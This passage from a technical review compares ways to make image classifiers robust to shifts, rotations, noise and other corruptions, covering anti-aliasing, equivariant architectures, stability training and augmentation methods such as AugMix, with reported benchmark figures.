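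Combining transformations makes the ranges that can be certified much smaller, because cutting the range of each of four parameters into ten pieces makes 10,000 combinations to check. Yang, Laurel and colleagues certified 42.3% of CIFAR-10 images for a combination of scaling by 1%, rotation by 1 degree, a contrast change of 1% and a brightness change of 0.001. That brightness change is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. Voting works for wider ranges, and Li and colleagues used it to certify 54.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 23.4% of ImageNet images for combined scaling and brightness changes of up to 30% each. Ordinary networks classified 11.6% and 8.8% of images correctly, respectively, when attacked with the same combination.

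Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, check very large classifiers with a global search over a few transformation parameters. The search takes seconds per image on a 50-layer ResNet. It treats the network as a black box, so any guarantee depends on an assumption about how fast the network's scores can change between the points it tries.

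Every method also needs a formula for the transformation. In *GSmooth*, Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022) criticise the earlier voting methods for covering only simple transformations that are easy to handle mathematically. There is no exact formula for dirt on a sign or for evening light, and even a rotation proof covers only one way of interpolating and filling the corners. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) moves closer to real cameras by certifying changes of perspective. Using networks from a verification competition, it certified 61% of cases on MNIST and 69% on CIFAR-10 for a sideways tilt (roll) of up to 5 degrees. For an upward or downward tilt (pitch) of the same size, it certified only 5% and 10%. On the competition's traffic-sign networks, it certified nothing for any of the six camera movements tested. The proof tool ran out of time on 178 of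 those cases, so the zeros don't show that every sign has a viewpoint that fools the network.

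## Experiments that change the architecture

Instead of augmenting the training data, researchers can design the network itself to tolerate a transformation, so that its tolerance depends less on which examples the training set contains. Most work on such designs concerns translation and rotation.

### Why a shift changes the answer

When an image shifts, the responses of a convolution shift with it. If a network contained only convolutions and operations on single values, and then averaged each feature map over all positions, a shift would change its output only through effects at the edges, because an average doesn't depend on where the values are.

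Real networks also subsample, keeping only every second value in each direction at several points, so the argument does not hold for them. Keeping the first, third, fifth and seventh values of the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 gives 0, 0, 0, 0. If the row moves by one place, it becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the same rule gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The one-place shift has completely changed the next layer's input. Engineers call this effect aliasing. It occurs when sampling is too sparse and fine detail turns into a false coarse pattern, and it also makes wheels in a film seem to turn backwards.

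A shift by two places doesn't change the result in this example, because the sampled positions line up with the pattern again. Each further subsampling step doubles the shift needed for this to happen. After five steps, as in the VGG networks, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are sure to leave the result unchanged, again ignoring the edges. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) showed that a one-pixel shift could drastically change the output of modern networks, even though they were convolutional and had been trained with augmentation.

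### Blurring before subsampling

The textbook remedy is to blur first. If each value in the row becomes the average of itself and its neighbour, every value is 0.5, and it no longer matters which ones the network keeps. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, fitted this remedy into existing designs. Many networks take the maximum of neighbouring values and subsample in a single step, which Zhang splits into three:

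1. take the maximum at every position;
2. blur the result with fixed weights;
3. keep every second value.

For the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the ordinary step gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but it gives 1, 1, 1, 1 after the row is shifted by one. With blur weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it, which are closer but still different.

Zhang measured consistency, the share of cases in which two random shifts of the same photograph receive the same class. Like the flip rate, consistency doesn't depend on whether the class is correct. On ImageNet, blurring raised consistency from 89.2% to 91.3% for a ResNet-50 and from 78.2% to 82.5% for AlexNet. Doubling the ResNet's depth without blurring raised its consistency by only 0.6 percentage points. Blurring also slightly raised every network's accuracy on unchanged photographs.

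In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, Zhang compared the blur directly with augmentation by training a VGG network with and without the blur (here the widest one, which averages over seven values) and with and without random shifts in training.

| | Consistency | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Shifts in training | 96.6% | 93.8% |
| Blur | 98.1% | 93.0% |
| Both | 98.8% | 93.2% |

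The blur alone gave more consistent predictions than augmentation alone, but slightly less accurate ones. When Zhang let training adjust the blur weights, consistency fell (from 98.4% to 97.3% for a blur over five values) because the ordinary loss does not reward it.

Blurring can't make a network fully invariant, because later layers can enlarge the small differences that remain. The two blurred rows above both average 0.75. But if the next layer subtracts 0.75 and then applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the averages become 0.125 and 0. In the 2018 study of small transformations, a one-pixel shift still had up to a 20% chance of changing a blurred network's answer on images unlike those in training. Blurring also destroys detail that the network might need, so *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) lets the network predict a different blur for each location.

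### Choosing the grid and removing the aliasing

Taking every second value from the row 0, 1, 0, 1 gives either all zeros or all ones, depending on the starting position. Shifting the row by one swaps these two candidates. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) keep the candidate with the largest sum of squares, which in this example is the row of ones both before and after the shift. An image has four candidates at each subsampling step. The method adds no trainable parameters.

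With this change, the consistency of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 100%, and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. On CIFAR-10, consistency was 100% even before training. However, these tests used wrap-around shifts, in which pixels that leave the picture on the right reappear on the left. When Chaman and Dokmanić used ordinary crops with zeros around the edges on CIFAR-10, consistency rose only from 90.8% to 95.1%, about as much as with a five-value blur.

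Learned invariance weakened on unfamiliar images. A ResNet-18 trained on randomly shifted CIFAR-10 images was 97.8% consistent on ordinary test images, but only 84.9% consistent when the test images were upside down. The network that chose its grid from the content stayed at 100%. But both networks classified about 45% of the upside-down images correctly, so the fully consistent network often gave the same wrong label to every shifted copy of an image.

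Camera movement can shift an image by a fraction of a pixel, and a half-pixel shift produces values that none of the four candidates contains. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, dealt with such shifts by removing aliasing from every layer. Besides subsampling, the sharp corner in ReLU causes aliasing, because it creates arbitrarily fine detail that no pixel grid can represent. They replaced the activation function in ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, with the polynomial $a_0+a_1x+a_2x^2$, whose coefficients the network learns. Squaring a signal at most doubles its highest frequency, so the layer can compute the polynomial on a denser grid, filter out the new frequencies and return to the original grid without aliasing. They also had to change the normalisation layers, which rescale each position by a different amount.

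The last column of the table gives worst-case accuracy over wrap-around shifts of up to 31.5 pixels in half-pixel steps.

| Network | Accuracy, unchanged | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts | Accuracy, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% | 73.7% |
| With grid chosen from content | 82.1% | 100.0% | 93.2% | 79.7% |
| Alias-free | 81.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 81.0% |

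The alias-free network loses one point of accuracy, mostly because of the new normalisation, but its worst-case accuracy rises by seven points. Training took 418 hours instead of 84 on eight graphics processors, and classifying an image took more than six times as long. Michaeli and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap.

Their test on common corruptions supports the finding about upside-down images. As noise, blur and other damage grew more severe, the two other networks lost more accuracy to shifts, from 5% to as much as 23% of their accuracy without shifts. The alias-free network lost no accuracy to shifts. The mathematical guarantee holds only for wrap-around shifts with ideal interpolation. Such shifts are realistic for a 360-degree camera or an object on a uniform background, but not for most photographs.

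### When a camera moves by one pixel

Turning a camera very slightly moves the scene by a pixel, so one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new strip of the scene enters on the other side. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested such shifts by moving a 224-by-224-pixel crop window within a 256-by-256-pixel photograph. They chose 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object lies inside every possible window, so no shift could cut it off.

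The study compares the effect of architecture, using the alias-free network, with the effect of scale, using OpenCLIP and DINOv2. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained without labels on a very large image collection. The baselines are ResNet-50 and two sizes of ConvNeXt, all trained on ImageNet.

One measure is the share of photographs whose predicted class stays the same under every shift of up to a given size. The other is based on the network's representation, the several hundred to two thousand numbers it computes before the final classification step. For each shifted version of a photograph, Shifman and Weiss found which of 1,300 photographs of the same category had the closest representation, and checked whether this nearest neighbour stayed the same. This stability matters for systems that use the representation for other purposes,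 such as image search. The measure is very strict, because when two photographs are almost equally close, a tiny change can switch which one is nearest, often without practical harm.

| Network | Accuracy | Class held, 1 pixel | Neighbour held, 1 pixel | Class held, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 86.5% | 46.3% | 69.8% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 78.3% | 89.8% | 59.2% | 75.2% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 83.5% | 94.4% | 65.6% | 85.7% |
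| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 85.4% | 57.0% | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| Alias-free | 74.9% | 97.3% | 89.8% | 87.7% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4% | 98.8% | 95.1% | 89.5% |

The closest comparison is between the alias-free network and the small ConvNeXt on which it is based. The worst one-pixel shift changed the predicted class for 2.7% of photographs with the alias-free network and 10.2% with the ConvNeXt, so removing aliasing helps with realistic shifts too. But the guarantee of 100% doesn't hold for these shifts. One new column makes up less than half a percent of the picture, but it changed the nearest neighbour for a tenth of the photographs.

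The results for scale are mixed. DINOv2 did much better than ResNet-50, but OpenCLIP did slightly worse, despite training on over a thousand times as many images. The test assigned classes by nearest neighbours for OpenCLIP but with a trained classifier for most other networks, which may explain part of the difference.

If the accuracy and robustness figures describe the same photographs, DINOv2 had better worst-case accuracy under one-pixel shifts than the alias-free network, even though its answers changed more often. DINOv2 classified 84.1% of photographs correctly, and its answer changed for 6.5%, so it must have classified at least 77.6% correctly under every one-pixel shift. The alias-free network's worst-case accuracy can't exceed 74.9%, its accuracy without any shift.

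The last row of the table shows a remedy by Shifman and Weiss that works with any trained network. Given an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the program

1. considers every possible crop of 140 by 140 pixels;
2. gives each crop a score that depends only on the pixels inside it;
3. picks the crop with the highest score, provided that it also beats its eight neighbours and doesn't lie at the edge;
4. runs the network on that crop alone.

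The score used to select a crop must be the same wherever that crop lies in the picture, so that the same crop is usually selected when the photograph is shifted. The score need not identify the object. One version multiplies the pixels by fixed random numbers, adds the results and keeps the remainder after a division.

The chance of this follows from counting. There are 85 × 85 positions for the crop in one image. All the versions shifted by up to one pixel together contain 87 × 87 different crops, of which 83 × 83 appear in every version. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, it is one of the shared crops with a probability of $(83/87)^2$, or 91%. For an image of width $n$, crops of width $k$ and shifts of up to $\Delta$ pixels, the probability is at least

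$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2.$$

For shifts of nine pixels, the formula's figure falls to 42%. The measured figures are much higher because the network often gives two different crops the same class. The formula describes a share of images and assumes a score that favours no position, so it doesn't guarantee robustness for any particular photograph.

The drawback is that the network receives only 39% of the picture. DINOv2 lost between 1.5 and 1.7 points of accuracy, depending on the score, and the large ConvNeXt lost between 4.5 and 5.4. By the same arithmetic as before, DINOv2 with crop selection classified between 81.2% and 82.4% of photographs correctly under every one-pixel shift. Without crop selection the figure is between 77.6% and 84.1%, so we can't tell from the published results whether the method increased the number of photographs that are always classified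 correctly.

### A pooling change that helped only with shifts

Besides subsampling, another weakness of VGG networks is that they end in fully connected layers. These layers have a separate weight for every position, so a feature's effect on the output depends on where it appears. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, took the pretrained convolutional layers of a VGG-16 and averaged each feature map over all positions before the final layer. One variant averaged only the last feature maps, and another also averaged feature maps from earlier layers.

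The unmodified network lost an average of 9 points of accuracy when images from 160 ImageNet categories were shifted by up to 50 pixels in each direction. The network that averaged only its last maps lost 6 points, and the one that also averaged earlier maps lost 5. Average accuracy was 64% for the unmodified network, 66.4% for the second and 63.6% for the third. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tiled copies of each photograph into a mosaic and shifted the mosaic to avoid black edges, which amounts to a wrap-around shift. The gain under realistic shifts could therefore be smaller.

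The change did not improve robustness to rotation or scaling. All versions lost accuracy steadily as the angle grew to 20 degrees, and the unmodified network remained among the best, with more than 62%. The variant with averages from several depths did worst. The lack of improvement is to be expected, because averaging discards where a filter responded, but the filters still respond to edges in a particular direction. The paper also calls architectural invariance a better strategy than augmentation, but it includes no network trained with augmentation.

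An experiment on handwritten digits shows that the remaining sensitivity to shifts comes from pooling. As the digits moved, accuracy peaked at every second pixel when the pooling windows were two pixels wide, and at every third pixel when they were three pixels wide.

### Layers built for rotation

The group-equivariant networks that Cohen and Welling introduced in 2016 apply each filter at every position and in several orientations. For quarter-turns, a layer applies the filter upright and turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which produces four feature maps. When the image turns by 90 degrees, each map turns with it, and the four maps change places in a cycle. Later layers combine the maps while preserving this pattern. If the network finally averages over all positions and all four orientations, its output is the same for every quarter-turn of the image. Weiler and Cesa later set out a general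 framework that includes finer rotations, although the equivariance is only approximate for these on a pixel grid.

The alternative is to train an ordinary network on rotated images. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) compares the two approaches using VMamba, a recent architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Both versions were trained on a hundred-category subset of ImageNet with four ranges of rotation, from none to the full circle. Full-circle augmentation lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on upright images from 88.0% to 86.5%. Across the four quarter-turns, its accuracy then varied between 85.0% and 86.5%. The equivariant version stayed between 88.4% and 88.6% whatever the training range. Augmentation therefore achieved most of the robustness, but accuracy fell somewhat and still varied slightly with orientation.

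The gap was much larger in *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026), which trained ConvNeXt networks from scratch on nine image data sets. Adding quarter-turn augmentation lowered average accuracy by 7.7 points. Networks with built-in invariance scored 13 points higher than the augmented ones, and so about 5 points higher than the plain ones. A version that used the same equivariant layers but passed the orientation on to the final classifier, instead of averaging it away, gained another 5 points. This fits the example of the "keep right" and "keep left" signs, which differ only by a quarter-turn. Because this most accurate design can give different answers for different orientations, its advantage is not evidence that invariance is useful.

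On the full ImageNet, *REViT* (2026) reports 79.3% accuracy for a transformer with built-in rotation and reflection symmetry, compared with 72.1% for a somewhat larger ordinary transformer trained with rotated and mirrored images. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary transformer trained without rotations, and full rotation augmentation lowered accuracy in both of the other studies. So some of the seven-point gap is probably due to the augmentation lowering the ordinary transformer's accuracy, rather than to the symmetry raising the new model's. The new model also includes convolutions, which the ordinary transformer lacks.

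### Turning the image to a standard pose

Another approach is to leave the classifier unchanged and straighten the image first. For quarter-turns, a program could make all four turned copies, compute a score for each from its pixels, and classify only the copy with the highest score. If someone turns the original image by 90 degrees, the program gets the same four copies in a different order and picks the same one. This makes any classifier exactly invariant to quarter-turns with a single run of the network. Choosing a sampling grid or a crop based on the image's content works on the same principle.

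A fixed score may select a pose that was rare in training, such as a stop sign lying on its side, so Kaba and colleagues train a second network to choose the pose. Any such method still has difficulty with near-ties between poses. A stop sign without its lettering looks almost the same after every quarter-turn, so a little noise can change which copy is chosen, and the classifier then receives a quite different image.

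For small tilts, the program also has to estimate the angle and interpolate pixels. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml tested a system whose scores dropped sharply when it had to transform the image it received. The spatial transformer layer is another trained correction of this kind, and its design does not guarantee that two tilted versions of a sign will end up in the same pose.

### Building a symmetry in or learning it, at equal compute

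Equivariant networks often use more computation per parameter, so an ordinary network with the same computing budget could be larger or train for longer. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares, at equal compute, an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections in space. The task was physical simulation rather than image classification. Each network received the positions of several colliding three-dimensional objects at two moments and had to predict their next positions.

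One series of experiments held compute fixed and varied the number of different training examples by a factor of 100,000. With few examples, the equivariant transformer was clearly better than an ordinary transformer. The ordinary transformer largely caught up when each example was given a new random position and orientation on every pass, provided it made enough passes through the data.

In the other series, data were practically unlimited and the training budget ranged from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. The equivariant transformer needs about ten times as many operations per parameter and piece of input, so it had to be smaller or train on less data. It still had the lower error at every budget, by a similar factor each time. Augmentation can make up for a shortage of data, but these results suggest that learning a symmetry also takes computation that building it in would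 save.

That advantage is in the number of operations rather than in training time. Brehmer and colleagues found that two models with the same operation count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently. The benefit may well be smaller for image classifiers, because the laws of collision have an exact symmetry if the direction of gravity rotates with the scene, whereas photographs have a usual way up and lose their corners when rotated.

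Computation at test time also matters. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate*, an equivariant model learned a task with a twelve-member symmetry group from 400 examples. A model that used augmentation only during training did not reach the target accuracy for any group with three or more members. Averaging this model's outputs over the whole group at test time made it match the equivariant model. The two methods then carry out the same calculation, provided they use the same underlying network and training settings.

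Augmentation changes a network's internal representations as well as its outputs. *SEIS* (2026) measured how predictably the representations of a ResNet-18 respond to geometric transformations such as rotation and scaling. Training with those transformations raised this equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62.

Built-in symmetry doesn't always require extra computation. *Quick ViTs* (2025) uses it to make vision transformers faster. The paper builds on earlier work in which classifiers with mirror symmetry needed fewer operations and kept their accuracy. It also examines how much arithmetic the hardware performs for each number moved to or from memory, which a count of operations leaves out.

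## Experiments on perturbations that were not in training

The pooling change that made VGG-16 more stable under shifts did not make it more robust to rotation, and designers cannot build a separate layer for every road condition. The second, broader claim is that a classifier can be robust to changes that its designer did not anticipate and its training data did not include. Whether this holds depends a good deal on how much the test changes differ from those in training. The mildest case is a type of change seen in training but applied at a new strength.

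### Stronger than in training

In the hue experiments by Mertens and colleagues, augmentation left a substantial loss of accuracy under shifts much stronger than those in training. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared augmentation with a method that might fade more slowly outside its range. Stability training minimises

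$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\,D\big(f(x),f(x')\big),$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ a distorted copy, $D$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs and $\alpha$ a weight. Yang and colleagues used a similar penalty, but their first term asks for the correct label on the distorted copy. Here the labels come only from clean images, so distorted copies have less chance to spoil what the network has learned about clean ones.

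Laermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on photographs from 200 ImageNet categories, first for 30 passes without distortion and then for ten more with either stability training or data augmentation. Under Gaussian noise, the best augmented network outperformed stability training near a noise level of 0.05, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, but did worse at weaker and stronger noise. Under some settings, augmentation also greatly reduced the network's accuracy on clean photographs. Mixing unchanged photographs into the training limited this loss but lowered the peak accuracy under noise.

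The authors picked the best network of each kind by its test result at that noise level, which favours a peak there. The stability-trained networks were picked the same way, but their results stayed fairly even across noise levels. Because stability training processes two copies of each image per step, the authors also gave augmentation twice as many passes, but augmentation's best result barely changed. For rotation, a symmetrical version of $D$ did best up to 30 degrees, the strongest tilt the authors considered realistic.

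### The same shift, made another way

Leaving aside new combinations, discussed with the traffic signs, the next step away from training is a familiar transformation produced by different software or a different camera. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* tests this with one-pixel shifts. One version crops a square window from a photograph, as standard training does, and moves the window by one pixel. Another shrinks the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, places it on a black canvas and moves it by one pixel. In both versions, the images before and after the shift look identical to a person.

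A pretrained ResNet-50's prediction changed for 6% of photographs when the window moved and for 20% when the picture moved on the black canvas, compared with 6% and 18% for VGG-16. Every photograph got the same shift, with no search for a harmful one. The size of the picture seems to matter more than the canvas. When the shrunken photographs were nearly as large as the network's usual input, the prediction changed about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for small ones on the more modern networks.

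In one experiment, three ResNet-50 networks were trained on CIFAR-10: one without augmentation, one on images shrunk and shifted on a black background, and one on images enlarged and cropped. Augmentation made the networks more invariant to shifts, but mainly for images produced in the same way as their own training images. The networks had apparently learned to tolerate shifts of images like those in training, not shifts in general.

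Even among ordinary crops, stability depended on how typical a photograph was, measured by its similarity to its ten closest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the classifier's answer for the most typical photographs, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. Photographs in ImageNet can vary widely in typicality because photographers tend to frame the same subject in similar ways. For example, almost every picture of a Tibetan terrier is a centred close-up of the dog's face.

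Part of this may be because unusual photographs are hard to classify, which leaves the two highest scores so close together that any small change can swap them. One network's confidence did predict how stable other networks were, though less well than similarity did. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiment with black and mirrored corners, most of the learned robustness carried over from one fill to the other, which is a reason not to overstate the problem.

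### Categories that training never showed transformed

Perin and Deny found that networks trained on rotated digits performed poorly on the one digit that never appeared upright in training. In *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020) tested whether the same holds for other transformations. They applied each of twelve transformations to some categories in training but not others, then tested the network on transformed images from both groups. Most experiments used AlexNet and FaceScrub, a set of face photographs in which each person is a category. They repeated the experiment for four of the transformations with ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where the photographs already contain tilted objects and varied colours.

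How much carried over to the untouched categories depended on the transformation:

- Colour changes carried over after only a few categories had appeared transformed, probably because the networks were already fairly robust to them.
- Blur and other filters carried over well, and increasingly so as more categories appeared transformed.
- Noise carried over about as well as the filters on ImageNet but less well on FaceScrub, where the noise was strong enough to hurt accuracy on every category.
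- Rotations by 90 and 180 degrees hardly carried over at all. Accuracy on the untouched categories rose by only a few percent, even when nearly all the others had appeared rotated.

A plausible reason is that blur changes every small patch of an image in the same way, whatever the patch shows, so a filter that works on blurred edges in one face will also work on them in another. A rotation moves the parts of an object to new places, so the later layers have to learn each new arrangement. The rotations tested were very large, however, so the result may not hold for a road sign tilted by ten degrees.

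When only one or two categories appeared transformed in training, the network classified transformed images of those categories almost perfectly because it had learned to use the transformation itself as a clue. For example, if the only blurred faces in training belong to one person, blur is excellent evidence for that person. The network tended to assign blurred photographs of other people to the few categories that had been blurred in training. The same problem could arise if someone collected night photographs only of stop signs.

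Jang and colleagues also looked inside the networks. If a unit's output is $a$ for an image and $a'$ for its transformed version, its invariance is

$$1-\frac{|a'-a|}{a'+a}.$$

The measure is 1 if a unit's output is the same for both images, 0 if the unit is active for only one of them, and 0.8 if the output falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Each unit's score is the average over the images for which it was active. For every transformation, robustness on the categories that were not transformed in training rose with this score. Robustness on the transformed categories did not require a high score, and for rotation some units specialised in upright images and others in rotated ones. A network can therefore do well on a test of the transformations it saw in training without having learned anything that would help with a new category.

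Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) studied a more common form of the problem in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*. In their data, the images in every category vary in the same ways, but some categories have very few examples. The networks were much less invariant to these variations on the small categories than on the large ones, even when the training method compensated for the imbalance.

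### From one kind of noise to another

The standard example of failure on a new kind of perturbation comes from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), by Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues. They grouped ImageNet photographs into sixteen everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, and trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted versions. One network was trained on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and another on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a random share of the pixels black or white. Each did well on the noise it had trained on, and the one trained on uniform noise did better than people. On the other kind of noise, both had accuracy close to the 6.25% expected from guessing.

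Training on more varied images didn't solve the problem. Two further networks were trained on eight kinds of image, including blurred, low-contrast and greyscale ones, with one of the two types of noise left out. Both did well on every kind they had been trained on. On the omitted noise, their accuracy was between 11% and 14%, although a network trained on that noise could exceed 70%.

The noise in this experiment was severe. Salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of pixels, and at least 50% at four of its eight levels. Uniform noise was always combined with conversion to greyscale and a reduction of contrast to 30%, so a network that had never trained on it was tested on three changes at once. The network with uniform noise left out of its training had trained on greyscale and low-contrast images, but never with that noise added. The networks did fail on unfamiliar noise, but they might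 have failed less completely in a milder test.

The study also tested people in nearly 83,000 trials, showing each image for a fifth of a second. People outperformed pretrained networks on most of the distortions, including some they had almost certainly never seen, such as scrambling the positions of an image's wave components. Robustness to unfamiliar distortions is therefore possible in principle, although people have a lifetime of experience with natural distortions such as rain, dusk and dirty windows.

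Laermann and colleagues also tested distortions that were not in training, and the results depended on the training method. When data augmentation used images that had been shrunk and enlarged again, even the best network scored almost 10% below the undistorted baseline on heavily compressed images. Stability training caused no such drop. It gave its best results on compression, shrinking and a simple pixel attack when it used Gaussian noise, even though the tested distortion itself was also available for training. Training with noise did not noticeably help either method with rotation or cropping.

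### Transfer among twenty-four transformations

Sehwag and colleagues measured the same kind of transfer on a larger scale. They trained a ResNet-50 on one transformation and tested it on the other twenty-three, again keeping the worst of 50 random settings for each photograph. The table gives average changes in worst-case accuracy on ImageNet, in percentage points, compared with a network trained without augmentation.

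| Group of the trained transformation | On that transformation | On others in its group | On the four other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | +27.8 | +10 | −2 to +4 |
| Random noise | +37.3 | +6 | −4 to +3 |
| Blur | +26.7 | +8 | −6 to +3 |
| Brightness and contrast | +26.8 | +20 | 0 |
| Weather | +37.7 | +9 | −3 to +2 |

For geometric changes and blur, about a third of the gain from training on one perturbation carries over to others in the same group, compared with about a sixth for noise. The low figure for noise agrees with the results of Geirhos and colleagues, though the noise group includes perturbations as different as fine grain and large missing blocks. The share is highest for brightness and contrast, but they are the only two members of their group, and both rescale the pixel values of the whole image.

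On ImageNet, training on one group of perturbations changed performance on the other groups by an average of −0.25 points, which is effectively no change. Training on noise, blur, weather or geometric changes made the network slightly worse under changes of brightness and contrast. On the ten-category subset, which has far fewer wrong answers to choose from, the average gain between groups was 2.3 points.

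Training on all twenty-four transformations together gave no protection against an attacker who can alter pixels individually. On the ten-category subset, accuracy was 0% when every colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. The weakness was much the same in the German traffic-sign test. Adding these attacks to training raised accuracy under them to 64% but reduced robustness to the physical transformations by between 1% and 5%.

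### Common corruptions and AugMix

By this evidence, training on one perturbation does little for a different one. Yet several augmentation methods report large gains on perturbations that their designers deliberately kept out of the training. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced. It applies fifteen common corruptions to the ImageNet test photographs, each at five severities:

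- three kinds of random noise;
- four kinds of blur, such as motion blur and poor focus;
- snow, frost, fog and changes of brightness;
- low contrast, elastic distortion, coarse pixels and JPEG compression.

The ImageNet-C score is a classifier's average error over all the benchmark's corruptions, so it measures average-case rather than worst-case robustness. CIFAR-10-C does the same with CIFAR-10 images.

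Adding noise to the training images is the simplest method that helps. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that training with Gaussian noise of a well-chosen strength also improved accuracy on corruptions other than noise. The strength may partly explain why their results differ from those of Geirhos and colleagues, whose training included images that noise had nearly destroyed. Rusak and colleagues then trained a second program to find the noise that harms the classifier most, while the classifier trained against that noise.

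AugMix, by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), uses only simple operations, none of them on the list of test corruptions. To make a training image, the program

1. makes three copies of the photograph $x$;
2. puts each copy through a chain $c_i$ of one to three operations drawn at random from a list of nine, five of them geometric (such as rotation and translation) and four of them changes of colour (such as reducing the number of colour levels);
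3. blends the three results with random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1;
4. blends the outcome with the original in a random proportion $m$.

The result is

$$x'=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x).$$

The last step keeps many of the images close to the original, so even unusual chains of operations rarely make the object unrecognisable. The full method also penalises the network for giving different outputs for the original and two such blends, much as stability training does.

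DeepAugment, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues published in 2020, passes a photograph through a network that normally reproduces its input, and alters the network's calculations as it does so. The output still shows the same object, but its colour and texture are distorted in ways that would be hard to write as a formula.

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) compared these methods on a ResNet-50. The error on ImageNet-C was 58.1% with standard training, 49.2% with AugMix, 48.8% with learned noise, 46.6% with DeepAugment, and 41.0% with AugMix and DeepAugment together. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix cut the error of a smaller network from 27.0% to 11.1%. The networks for learned noise and DeepAugment came from the original papers, which used different training settings, so small differences between the ImageNet-C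 figures mean little.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

Mintun and colleagues questioned what such gains mean. Training that excludes a named corruption can still include images that look like it. AugMix, for example, contains no blur, but it does shift and blend images, which can produce the same result. If a row of dark pixels with one bright pixel (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) is blended in equal parts with a copy shifted one place to the left and another shifted one place to the right, the result is 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0. A motion blur three pixels wide would give exactly the same row.

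In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, Mintun and colleagues trained several networks, each on blends of a single basic operation, and tested all of them on motion blur. Training on translation, shearing or rotation lowered the error well below that of standard training. Training on colour operations did not help.

To test the idea more widely, they needed a measure of how closely an augmentation resembles a corruption. They took a network with standard training and used the numbers in its last hidden layer, written $\hat f(x)$, to describe an image. A transformation $t$ then has the description

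$$F(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big],$$

which is the average change it causes in those numbers. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation and a corruption is

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|F(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[F(c)]\big\|,$$

where $A$ is a large sample of transformations from the augmentation and $c$ runs over random versions of the corruption.

Mintun and colleagues measure the distance from a corruption to the closest transformation that the augmentation produces, rather than to the average of those transformations, because a network needs few examples to learn from. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (their name for salt-and-pepper noise), the error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise made up almost none of the mixture. To see how the two distances can differ, suppose two numbers are enough to describe a transformation, the corruption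 lies at (1, 0), and the augmentation produces transformations at (0.9, 0.1), (−2, 1) and (0, 3). The closest is 0.14 away from the corruption, but the average of the three is 1.93 away.

They then trained a network on each of the 512 subsets of the nine basic operations and compared each subset's distance from a corruption with the network's error on it. For twelve of the fifteen corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation was above 0.6, so augmentations closer to a corruption usually gave a lower error on it. Published methods mostly followed the same trend. Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to a square part of each image, came close to the noise corruptions, as expected. It also came close to glass blur, which is less surprising given that glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels at random. Brightness was an exception, with a poor correlation between distance and error.

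### A second set of corruptions

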